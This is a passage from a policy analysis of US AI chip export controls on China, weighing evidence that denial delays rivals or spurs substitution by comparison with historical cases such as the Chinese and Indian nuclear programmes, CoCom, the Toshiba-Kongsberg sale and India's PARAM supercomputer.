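These results conflict less than they seem to, because the restrictions differed. The 2007 rule took particular goods away from thousands of firms that could otherwise operate normally, and their sales fell by only 3.4%. A listing on the Entity List cuts a single firm off from almost all American technology and often from its American partners. Both studies that looked at suppliers found that the suppliers became more inventive, which supports the substitution argument, since a ban on chips puts Huawei in the supplier's position. But Huawei is also on the Entity List and cannot freely buy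 the machines and memory it needs, so the less encouraging results apply to it as well.

None of the four studies isolates the effect of the AI chip controls imposed since 2022. Patents also measure inventive effort and are a weak guide to output, because a firm can patent a better memory design years before any factory can produce it in quantity.

### Chips and the machines that make them

The substitution effect depends on whether Chinese factories can get the machines they need to fill Huawei's extra orders. While machines are scarce, those orders mostly lengthen waiting lists and raise prices. Higher prices still give Chinese makers more money to invest, so the shortage delays the substitution effect but doesn't eliminate it.

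The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that Huawei had gained market share, but that Chinese chipmakers generally struggled to match American products, partly because they could not get the best foreign equipment. The main obstacle is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength lets them print very fine patterns in one pass. Without these machines, Chinese factories have to print the finest patterns in several passes on older ones, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Bernstein analysts cited by Geopolitechs did not expect China's capacity to make AI chips to expand much until about 2027.

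High-bandwidth memory, the main bottleneck in the earlier estimates of Huawei's output, is an even tighter limit, and the technology needed to match Nvidia is advancing. According to CSIS, the H200 uses the third generation of this memory and one of TSMC's older production processes, while Nvidia's next product, Vera Rubin, uses the fourth generation and a newer process.

ITIF argues that Huawei can still compete by connecting more chips, and gives the example of its Atlas 950 system. That system connects 8,192 chips and, according to published plans, has 6.7 times the processing power of Nvidia's NVL144. But the Nvidia system has only 144 processors, so Huawei needs about 57 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the power. Using more chips makes up for the weakness of each one, but it also requires more of the memory that Huawei lacks.

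China may not stay dependent. The 2007 evidence suggests that suppliers respond when customers lose an import, and shortages of machines and memory give Chinese toolmakers and memory makers the same incentive. But these machines and memory chips are much harder to copy than most products on the 2007 list. For the next few years, their supply will probably affect Huawei's output more than Nvidia's H200 sales will.

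### What would show that access slows self-sufficiency

Testing the claim that access slows China down requires a period when American chips enter the country in large numbers and companies expect the sales to continue. The H200 episode met neither condition. If Beijing releases the chips in Hong Kong, researchers could compare the companies that receive them with similar companies that do not. It would support the substitution argument if companies cancelled orders for Huawei's chips or moved software back from CANN to CUDA, or if Huawei or Cambricon postponed a factory or a new chip because customers had returned to Nvidia. If the recipients bought as many domestic chips as before, the imports would only have added to China's computing power.

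Beijing could distort the comparison by requiring companies to buy Chinese chips in return for H200s. Orders for domestic chips might then rise along with imports because of the requirement, so the increase would be little evidence of what companies prefer.

A small slowdown would not be enough to justify sales on these grounds. Three million H200s provide more computing power than Huawei would produce in four years at Epoch AI's upper limit for its 2026 output. Even if the sales stopped Huawei's production for a year, China would end that year with far more computing power than without them. To leave China with less in the long run, the sales would have to hold back its own industry for several years, and Beijing has so far limited imports to prevent that.

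## Comparing with earlier races: nuclear weapons and rockets

The H200 episode was too brief to test how steady access affects a rival's own industry, but nuclear weapons and rocket programmes can be followed over decades. In three of the cases below, a country lost foreign help partway through. In the fourth, India used foreign help in a way its suppliers objected to. All four programmes eventually succeeded, so we can use them to estimate roughly how long denial delays a determined government, but not how often it makes a government give up.

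| Programme | Starting event | First success | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| British atomic bomb | US law ends wartime sharing, August 1946 | 3 October 1952 | 6 years |
| Chinese atomic bomb | Moscow withholds a model bomb, June 1959 | 16 October 1964 | 5 years |
| Indian nuclear explosive | Canadian-supplied reactor starts up, July 1960 | 18 May 1974 | 14 years |
| Indian cryogenic rocket engine | Russia suspends a transfer of know-how, October 1993 | 5 January 2014 | 20 years |

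### Britain, 1946 to 1952

British scientists had helped to build the American bomb during the war, and Britain expected the sharing to continue. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* recounts that the bill behind the US Atomic Energy Act at first allowed some exchange of scientific information. But the version that President Truman signed in August 1946 made it a crime, punishable by death, to pass on "restricted data", which included civilian information. Britain had already made contingency plans to produce plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. It decided early in 1947 to build a weapon, and in October 1952 it tested a bomb of about 25 kilotons off the Australian coast, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*.

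The law probably delayed Britain's bomb by a year or two. The Soviet Union, which had spies in the American project and far more resources, needed four years from the end of the war to build a bomb. Britain took almost six years from its decision to build one. Some of the difference came from post-war poverty, and even with full American help Britain would have had to build reactors and wait for them to make plutonium.

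Britain was an ally, so there was no arms race between the two countries for the Act to slow or speed up. But the Act did not keep Britain dependent on the United States. Congress did not amend it to let cooperation resume until 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957 and shown that it could manage alone. The British test was not the only reason for the change, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, had also alarmed Washington that autumn.

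### China, 1954 to 1964

The Soviet Union gave China much more nuclear help than the United States had given Britain, but later withdrew it. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to explain why. In 1954 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was fighting for power at home and wanted Mao Zedong's support, so he agreed to help China with peaceful nuclear energy. Mao intended from the start to use that help to build a weapons programme. After Mao backed him again in 1957, Khrushchev agreed to help China build a bomb and promised a teaching model of one. Between 1955 and 1959 Moscow sent 233 experts to help design and build China's nuclear industry, and about 260 Chinese received training in nuclear engineering.

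Moscow tried to stay ahead while it helped China build a bomb. It let its experts explain only a design from 1951, and each could lecture only on the part he knew. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the Chinese programme, complained that the Soviets wanted China to copy outdated equipment so that the Soviet Union could keep a substantial lead. Jensen Huang and David Sacks had a similar idea when they proposed selling China chips that were two generations old.

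In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev began to fear that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. In June 1959 he withheld the model bomb, which by one account had been sitting in a guarded railway car for months. By late August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear experts had gone home. Only nine of the 30 planned nuclear projects were complete, and another nine shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

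Zhou Enlai, China's premier, responded to the Soviet refusal with a plan to build a bomb without help in eight years, and China did it in just over five. The project was named 596 because the refusal came in June 1959. Shen and Xia judge that the loss of Soviet help may have slowed the work considerably but came far too late to stop it, and that it may have strengthened Mao's resolve.

In a letter of June 1959, Moscow claimed that China would need at least two more years to make the material for a bomb. If so, China could hardly have tested one before mid-1961 even with full Soviet help, and the cut-off delayed its 1964 test by at most a little over three years. This estimate is rough, because Moscow wanted its refusal to sound harmless and had a reason to exaggerate how long China would have to wait anyway. The earlier Soviet help probably sped up the bomb by more than the cut-off delayed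 it, since Shen and Xia believe that China could not have tested one in 1964 without Soviet aid.

Moscow's refusal made its split with China worse but did not start it. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* describes a split that was already widening and that led Moscow to reduce its transfers step by step. The aid had not restrained China, which shelled Jinmen less than a year after Khrushchev promised it the bomb. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal a "blunder". The refusal came too late to stop the Chinese bomb, and it left Moscow with no further aid it could threaten to withhold.

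### India's nuclear test of 1974

Canada and the United States relied on India's promise to use their nuclear supplies peacefully. Canada agreed in 1955 to provide a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run, according to the Nuclear Museum. The agreement with Canada required India to ensure that the reactor and its products would be "employed for peaceful purposes only", as quoted by Abraham and Ramana. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, describes the agreement's safeguards as minimal. India insisted that the wording allowed it to set off explosions for peaceful purposes, such as moving earth.

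The suppliers had years of warning. Canada learned in 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear device. In 1970 Washington told India that it would not accept any explosion using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor as a peaceful use, according to Schneider in the American diplomatic cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion*. In 1972 the Canadian nuclear regulator thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. India tested a device in May 1974 and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) describes India as the first country to explode a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes.

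Access to the imported CIRUS reactor clearly sped India up, since CIRUS made most of the plutonium for the test. India's own larger reactor of this kind, Dhruva, did not start until August 1985, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*. That was 25 years after CIRUS, but CIRUS probably saved India less time than this, because without it the government would have had more reason to hurry.

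After the test, the suppliers tightened their terms. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules, and the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, argues that the law would not exist without CIRUS. The new rules required buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. Goods still reached India. In 1984, a West German company re-exported 95 kilograms of American beryllium, a metal that can make a bomb more efficient, to India.

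India did not test again until 1998, but the controls explain only part of that 24-year gap. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India Nuclear Overview* attributes India's decision not to follow up the test to international alarm. A shortage of plutonium can hardly explain the last 13 years, when the Dhruva reactor was running. Meanwhile, the rivalry with Pakistan grew. Pakistan had begun its own bomb programme after losing a war to India in 1971, and the Indian test gave it another reason to continue. It responded to India's 1998 tests with its own within three weeks.

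### India's rocket engine, 1991 to 2014

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which give more thrust per kilogram than other rocket fuels but must stay extremely cold. India wanted one to put heavy communications satellites into high orbit. In 1990 U.R. Rao, the head of India's space agency, ISRO, said advanced countries had taken 15 years to master the technology and that India would need eight, or less if another country shared its know-how. In January 1991 the Russian company Glavkosmos signed a contract to sell India engines and then teach it to make them (Frontline, *Cryogenic success*, 2014).

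The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missiles. It imposed sanctions on ISRO in May 1992, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal, curbs hit cryogenic engine project*. Russia suspended the contract in October 1993, according to ISRO's annual report, cited in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026). Under a new deal, Russia supplied seven finished engines without the know-how to build them, FlightGlobal reported. This resembles a policy of selling chips but not the machines that make them.

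India flew rockets with Russian upper stages from 2001 while it developed its own. Its first attempt with a domestic engine failed in April 2010, when a fuel pump started but then stopped. The second attempt put a satellite of almost two tonnes into orbit in January 2014, and the government told the Parliament of India (2014) that India was the sixth country to prove the technology.

The denial explains only part of the 20-year wait that ISRO's leaders blamed on it. Frontline's *Russian route* notes that the Indian engine was a close copy of the Russian one and that some drawings had arrived before the contract collapsed. The Space Review lists technical failures among the possible causes of delay. Police also arrested the engine project's director, Nambi Narayanan, in 1994 on spying charges that investigators later found to be false. If 15 years is normal for a country working alone, other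 troubles account for about five of the 20. If Russian teaching would have shortened those 15 years by between a third and two-thirds, the denial delayed India by five to ten years.

This was the longest of the four delays, but it did little to slow Indian missiles, which was its stated aim. According to The Wire Science, crews need days to fuel a cryogenic engine and mount it on a rocket, which makes it nearly useless for a weapon that must launch at short notice. India built its long-range missiles with solid fuel and tested one with a range of over 5,000 kilometres in 2012, two years before the cryogenic engine worked. A supplier can therefore delay a technology for a decade without preventing the capability it fears. In June 2016 the United States welcomed India into the missile regime that it had used against ISRO.

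The episode is also some of the best evidence for the substitution argument. According to The Wire Science, ISRO had begun its own development programme in 1986 but abandoned it to partner with Russia. Foreign supply therefore slowed a domestic effort, as advocates of chip sales predict. But India trusted its supplier and expected to receive the know-how as well, whereas Beijing trusts Washington much less and knows that the chips come without the machines to make them.

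### Studies of many countries

Researchers have also looked for patterns across all the countries that might have built a nuclear bomb, but they disagree about whether foreign help matters more than a government's wish to have one.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, statistically analysed more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish it, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that suppliers consider harmless, such as training scientists or building a research reactor. If the same is true of AI, a supplier gains little safety by approving chips only for civilian use.

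One weakness is that a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help, as Mao did, so the help can precede a weapons programme in the data without causing it. Also, fewer than a dozen countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so even a large relative increase in the chance of building them can leave that chance low for any one recipient.

Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, thinks the danger is overstated. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, he accepts that a civilian programme gives a country more technical capacity. But the programme also draws attention, so other governments are more likely to detect a secret weapons effort, and a country that relies on foreign fuel and reactors has more to lose from sanctions. The claim that a rival dependent on American chips will be more careful rests on similar reasoning. Dependence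 restrains a buyer best when suppliers can see what the buyer is doing and agree to punish it, and neither condition held for India before 1974.

Matthew Kroenig, one of the scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), had studied "sensitive" assistance, which he defined as help with weapon design, supplies of bomb material, or plants that can make it. His statistical study *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries that received such help were more likely to acquire the bomb than similar countries that did not. His definition includes the Soviet aid to China but excludes research reactors like CIRUS, even though India got its plutonium from CIRUS. The finding rests on few cases, and suppliers did not choose the recipients at random. Kroenig himself argues that they tend to help countries that share an enemy with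 them, and such countries already have strong reasons to want a bomb.

Applied to semiconductors, Kroenig's distinction would put chip-making machines in the sensitive group. Chips are harder to classify because selling them doesn't give the buyer factories, but they are, like bomb material, a direct input to the capability the supplier fears.

R. Scott Kemp, a physicist and former adviser to the State Department, doubts that suppliers can still control the key technology. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines the history of the gas centrifuge in 20 countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate out the kind that a bomb needs. Kemp found that 14 countries had built centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Lack of access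 to technology held countries back at first, but stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s. He concludes that policy should focus more on governments' motives.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reproduces a passage from Kemp's article about the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant employed 12,000 people at its peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and make enough uranium for one bomb a year.

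Kemp studied countries that tried to build centrifuges, so his cases leave out governments that export controls may have discouraged from trying. A country with a working centrifuge also doesn't necessarily have a bomb, but this supports his case about motives, because several countries with centrifuges, including Japan and the Netherlands, have never built nuclear weapons. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reads Kemp as asking for a better balance between controls and motives, without denying that controls have some value.

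### Why chips differ from bombs

Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, write that producing the bomb material is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. A bomb needs some tens of kilograms of enriched uranium or a few kilograms of plutonium, however many weapons other countries build. Even a slow programme therefore eventually produces enough, and the material keeps for decades. A small arsenal can also deter a country with a much larger one.

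AI developers need more computing power each year to stay at the frontier, and their chips quickly become outdated. Suppose a rival has enough chips for 100 simultaneous training runs the size of today's largest, and the largest run grows fivefold each year, as assumed earlier. If the rival gets no more chips, a single frontier run will need its entire stock in less than three years. If it doubles its stock every year, that point comes after about five years.

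Chris McGuire, who worked on the American controls in the Biden White House, relies on this difference. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, he says that the controls "get more punishing over time". He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may lack the computing power to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, unless the United States sells it a lot of chips. His host, Sebastian Mallaby, who once supported the controls but now doubts them, replies that Chinese models are only three to six months behind, and that how quickly companies and armies adopt AI may matter more than a gap that small.

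For any particular capability, however, AI is more like the bomb. By the rough estimate used earlier, the computing power needed to reach a given test score has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 100 in five years. If a supplier fears one specific use, such as a model that can design a weapon or break into power grids, withholding chips delays the rival but cannot shut it out for long. Withholding chips can still keep the rival behind the frontier for as long as training frontier models keeps taking more chips.

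The nuclear cases are also weak evidence of how a main rival reacts, because Britain was an American ally, India was not aligned with either superpower, and China was a Soviet ally when the aid began. The Western controls on computers sold to the Soviet bloc are a closer match in that respect. The Chinese case is still the most useful of the four for a supplier that plans to sell now and stop later if relations sour. The Soviet Union tried this, and by the time it stopped, China had learned enough to continue alone. China would learn less from chips alone than it did from Soviet engineers, so the same mistake would be easier to contain.

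## Comparing with earlier races: computers and satellites

The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc is a closer match for the chip controls than the nuclear and rocket cases, because it kept computers from a main rival for more than 40 years. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), made up of the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, ran the embargo from 1949 to 1994. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), CoCom was an informal arrangement without a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

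Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of goods, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines, that members would not sell to the bloc. Companies applied to their own governments for licences. A member could ask for an exception if it could show that a listed item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach the armed forces.

### How far Soviet computing lagged

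The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found an American lead in every field. The CIA measured the lead by comparing the years when similar American and Soviet civilian products first reached customers.

| Technology | American lead, late 1984 |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor working memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes (large computers for data processing) | 7 to 8 years |
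| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| Fast magnetic disks | About 10 years |

Counting quality and quantity would have added several years to these leads. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Even so, the agency thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military and civilian projects. Ordinary industry and the allies in Eastern Europe had too few. Limiting a rival's total computing power may therefore hurt its civilian economy well before it hurts its weapons programmes.

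Lind and Mastanduno cite a US Defense Department calculation that the American lead over the Soviet Union in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s because the Soviets acquired so much Western technology. But the CIA expected the lead in computers to grow again in the late 1980s, as the West and Japan were advancing faster.

### Why it lagged

In 1967 the Soviet Union announced a family of mainframes called Ryad, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR*. Its designers copied IBM's System/360, an American family from 1964. They hoped to save time and money, according to another CIA report, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, and to run the many programs already written for IBM machines. But they could not start copying a machine until it existed, and the first Ryad computers reached customers seven to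 eight years after the IBM models they imitated. The second generation, based on IBM's next family, was just as late.

The 1985 assessment gives nine reasons for the Soviet lag, and Western export controls are not among them, at least in the declassified text. Factory managers had to meet production quotas and gained little by risking a new product. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already done, so they repeated work. Officials also feared that widespread computers would weaken their control of information.

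Some Soviet imports achieved little. In December 1976, a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan, Soviet Armenia, for making a type of computer memory used in American missiles. The company itself stopped making that type of memory the same year. The factory could produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, under 5% of capacity, apparently because Soviet metals were too poor.

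Denial still had some effect. In an older memorandum, the CIA credited CoCom and American rules with keeping out the chip-production technology that the Soviet computer industry "desperately needs". Maurice Mountain, who directed export controls at the Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, though he was judging his own department's work. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet technology imports, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Denial may explain a few years of the lag, but Soviet planning and the decision to copy IBM probably explain more.

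Hanson also studied the Soviet chemical industry, which imported a great deal of Western equipment and came to depend on further imports. Soviet plant managers once made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and making three anticlockwise turns. Advocates of chip sales hope China will become similarly dependent, but Chinese companies learn from imports far better than Soviet ones did. Lind and Mastanduno point out that China built its solar industry partly on foreign expertise and now accounts for 80% of the world's solar cell exports.

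### Testing three lessons from CoCom

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons for the controls on China: the list of controlled goods grows until enforcement weakens, the target country obtains the technology anyway, and the controls divide the allies.

CoCom's list tended to grow. A 1976 Pentagon report recommended controlling the know-how to design and make products, and officials then listed 15 broad areas of critical technology. In the 1980s the Defense Department still wanted controls on personal computers sold in ordinary shops. But the growing list was only part of the problem, because some of the worst leaks came while governments were relaxing the rules during the 1970s détente. Governments came to grant thousands of exceptions a year, and one of them let an American company sell precision machines that probably made Soviet missiles more accurate. The chip controls have not grown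 steadily either. Washington dropped the diffusion rule in 2025 and opened the way for H200 sales in 2026.

There is strong evidence that the Soviet Union obtained controlled technology. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal it. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. American and West German companies also helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory. The Soviet experience applies less well to AI chips, because a stolen design can serve a whole industry, while a smuggled chip adds only its own computing power. Smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China, but a control that stops half the flow still withholds a lot of computing power.

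The United States and its allies quarrelled most bitterly over a Soviet gas pipeline. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to European companies, and European governments told those companies to fulfil their Soviet contracts anyway. Lind and Mastanduno expect cooperation to be harder now. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of the allies' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. This is good reason to doubt that allies will accept broad controls. Controls on AI chips alone need fewer partners, because few companies design and make the chips.

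### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The most notorious breach of CoCom's rules involved machines for cutting ship propellers. In April 1981 a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links bought four from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, for $17.4 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each was two storeys high, could move along nine axes at once and could shape propellers nine metres across. CoCom banned sales of machines with three or more independent axes, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry these had two. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls and claimed they were for simpler machines. Toshiba Machine sold four more in 1983, disguised as drilling equipment.

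Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests. Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind after learning that French companies were breaking the same rules by selling the Soviets similar equipment.

The machines went to Leningrad, where they could make smoother propellers for quieter submarines. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be of much use. The machines cannot explain all the progress in Soviet submarines, because the first two were in place only by December 1983. National Security Journal's *Russia's Victor III-Class Submarine Has a Message for the U.S. Navy*, a popular account, describes a very quiet Soviet submarine in the late 1970s and gives much of the credit to secrets from an American spy ring.

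Washington confronted Japan in 1986, and Japan denied the breach until the following year, according to a chronology in *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article from the CIA's internal journal. Congress imposed sanctions on the companies in August 1988. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* explains that the convictions covered only parts and software they had supplied later, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed. The dispute strained the alliance, but it also led to stronger controls. A year after the scandal, The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* found that Japan had revised its export rules and was enforcing them much more strictly.

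The eight machines cost about $28 million and could make propellers for a whole fleet. Chip-making machines are the nearest equivalent today, so a small leak of them can do more harm than a much larger leak of finished chips.

### India's PARAM computer

The United States refused to sell India the supercomputer it requested but sold it a weaker one. India had asked for a two-processor X-MP/24 from Cray, the leading American maker, to forecast the weather. In October 1987 the two governments agreed on a single-processor X-MP/14 for $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of parliament, that the smaller machine met India's needs. *Supercomputing in India*, by the state-run Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), gives a simpler account in which the United States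 denied India a supercomputer and India built its own, through C-DAC.

A second sale fell through. Cray built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials argued for two years over how to prevent its use in nuclear weapons work. India gave up waiting in December 1992, according to Auerbach (1993), reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). By then the design was so old that Cray could not find another buyer.

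India had meanwhile founded C-DAC in August 1988 with a three-year budget of about $12 million. Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, attributes the decision to delays in getting the weather computer and to confidence in India's own engineers. C-DAC's engineers connected 256 small processors and divided each problem among them. The engineers delivered the first full machine, the PARAM 8000, in August 1991, on time and within budget. They had developed everything except the chips, which India imported.

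The PARAM 8000 had a peak speed of 1,000 megaflops, or a billion calculations per second. A Cray X-MP processor could complete two operations every 8.5 nanoseconds, according to NCAR's *CRI Cray X-MP*, which comes to 235 megaflops. By peak speed, PARAM was therefore about twice as fast as the two-processor Cray that Washington had refused to sell. But it reached only 100 to 200 megaflops in real applications, less than the peak of a single Cray processor. Crays also ran below their peak, so the PARAM 8000 was perhaps a rough match for the Cray that India was allowed to buy. A newspaper's claim that a later PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Bangalore machine is probably also based on peak speeds.

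India finished this substitute about four years after the refusal, and had the smaller Cray for part of that time. By 1993 C-DAC had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany, and charged about $350,000 for a PARAM. Cray's director of international trade complained that the US government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against nuclear proliferation, replied that the policy had worked because it had forced India to develop its own machine.

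By refusing, the United States also lost some control over how India used supercomputers. The conditions on the weather service's Cray kept out engineers who wanted to do calculations for missiles and combat aircraft. No foreign government could impose such conditions on PARAM. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that by 1996 Washington had relaxed its restrictions and Cray was selling in India again.

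### China's supercomputers after 2015

In 1992, when Washington was debating whether to sell China a Cray supercomputer, Cray said that China would be about seven years behind even with the new machine, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). By June 2013 China had the world's fastest computer, Tianhe-2, built with American processors from Intel. It ran at 33.9 petaflops, or 33.9 thousand trillion calculations per second, in a standard test (TOP500, 2015).

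The National University of Defense Technology, which built Tianhe-2, planned to upgrade it with newer Intel chips. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply them, then refused to grant one, according to an Intel statement on WikiChip. In February 2015 the department blacklisted the university and three Chinese supercomputer centres. eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* reports that the officials responsible believed the machines were being used in "nuclear explosive activities".

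The university replaced Intel's accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculating, with its own Matrix-2000. Each Matrix-2000 had a peak speed of 2.46 teraflops (trillion calculations per second), compared with 1.0 for the Intel chip, according to TOP500's *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017) reported that the upgrade was a quarter complete in September 2017 and due to finish in November. The new machine, Tianhe-2A, had a planned peak of about 94 petaflops, up from 55. The planned completion date was less than three years after the blacklisting, and an upgrade with Intel's chips would also have taken some of that time.

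By then China had another supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, which used processors designed in China and became the world's fastest in June 2016, at 93 petaflops. Its designers had almost certainly started before the blacklisting, which came only 16 months earlier. The Matrix-2000 was also in planning before the ban, according to WikiChip. The refusal therefore gave Chinese chips an important customer, consistent with the substitution argument, but the effort to design them had already begun despite years of access to Intel's processors.

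Tianhe-2A still used Intel chips as its main processors. Lind and Mastanduno write that the university also kept obtaining Intel's Xeon chips despite the ban. They quote the analyst Gregory Allen, who calls the ban "completely ineffective" against indirect sales through shell companies.

### American satellites after 1999

In March 1999 the United States began regulating commercial communications satellites as munitions, after allegations that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. The rules also covered American parts in foreign satellites, so a European manufacturer could need the US government's permission to export its own product. According to Lind and Mastanduno, American companies' share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005, and the rules gave foreign companies a reason to design American technology out of their products. The European manufacturer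 Thales Alenia Space sold satellites without the controlled parts, so Chinese rockets could launch them.

The controls may not explain the whole fall. The telecommunications boom ended during those years, and customers order so few large satellites that market shares can change quickly. Still, this case shows how controls aimed at a rival can benefit companies in allied countries, as ITIF's model predicts for semiconductors. AI chip makers would find it much harder to do without American technology. Emily Kilcrease, an analyst whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, says that virtually no chip can be made without some American tools or design software.

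### Delay, substitution and rivalry

| Case | Delay | Substitution | Change in rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computers, 1949 to 1994 | Perhaps a few years of a lag of 3 to 10 years | Copies of American machines, in small numbers | None that can be traced to the controls |
| Indian supercomputers, from 1987 | Up to 4 years | PARAM, built from imported chips and sold abroad | Little sign of any; Washington later relaxed its controls |
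| Chinese supercomputers, from 2015 | Under 3 years for Tianhe-2A | Chinese accelerators, already in planning | Not measured |
| American satellites, from 1999 | Not measured | European satellites without controlled American parts | Not measured |

Export refusals delayed particular Indian and Chinese supercomputers by a few years at most, partly because both countries could still get important parts. India imported the processors for PARAM, and China kept Intel's main processors in Tianhe-2A. The Soviet lag in computing lasted for decades because the Soviet economy was bad at turning knowledge into large numbers of reliable products. China's AI industry lacks the memory and machines it needs, but it is much better than Soviet industry at using what it gets. Export refusals will therefore probably delay China's AI chips for longer than they delayed these supercomputers, but the Soviet lag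 is a poor guide to how long.

The cases provide much less evidence about whether denying technology to a rival makes the rivalry more dangerous. The American-Soviet arms race intensified and eased with events such as the invasion of Afghanistan, and computer sales had at most a minor influence. Washington's relaxation of its supercomputer controls did not prevent India from testing nuclear weapons in 1998, but India had reasons for testing that had nothing to do with computers.

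### The programmes that nobody remembers

Histories of technology denial mostly describe programmes that succeeded, because governments and engineers like to celebrate them. C-DAC presents the American refusal as the start of its history and leaves out the Cray that India did receive. Countries that give up after a refusal have no success to celebrate, so anyone who counts only the famous cases will conclude that denial nearly always fails.

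The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* describes how American agencies argued for months before approving a Cray for a group of Israeli universities. Even several smaller computers approved for Israel were more powerful than anything it had, so despite its skilled engineers, Israel had apparently not built a substitute under the stricter earlier policy. The Soviet Union also planned a large computer, the BESM-10, which was meant to perform 15 million operations per second, but it had not appeared when Time reported on it in the year it was supposed to enter use.

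Researchers could correct for this bias by starting with every refused export licence and finding out what each buyer did next. If they counted projects that ended for other reasons as successes, denial would look more effective than it was. Many licence records are secret, and officials may have discouraged other buyers from applying.

The missing cases matter more for small countries than for China, which built a nuclear bomb and several leading supercomputers after losing foreign help or supplies. Even in China, though, companies and projects may fail without outsiders hearing of them, so the delays in successful programmes probably understate the average effect of denial.

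## Working out how the size of a lead changes risk-taking

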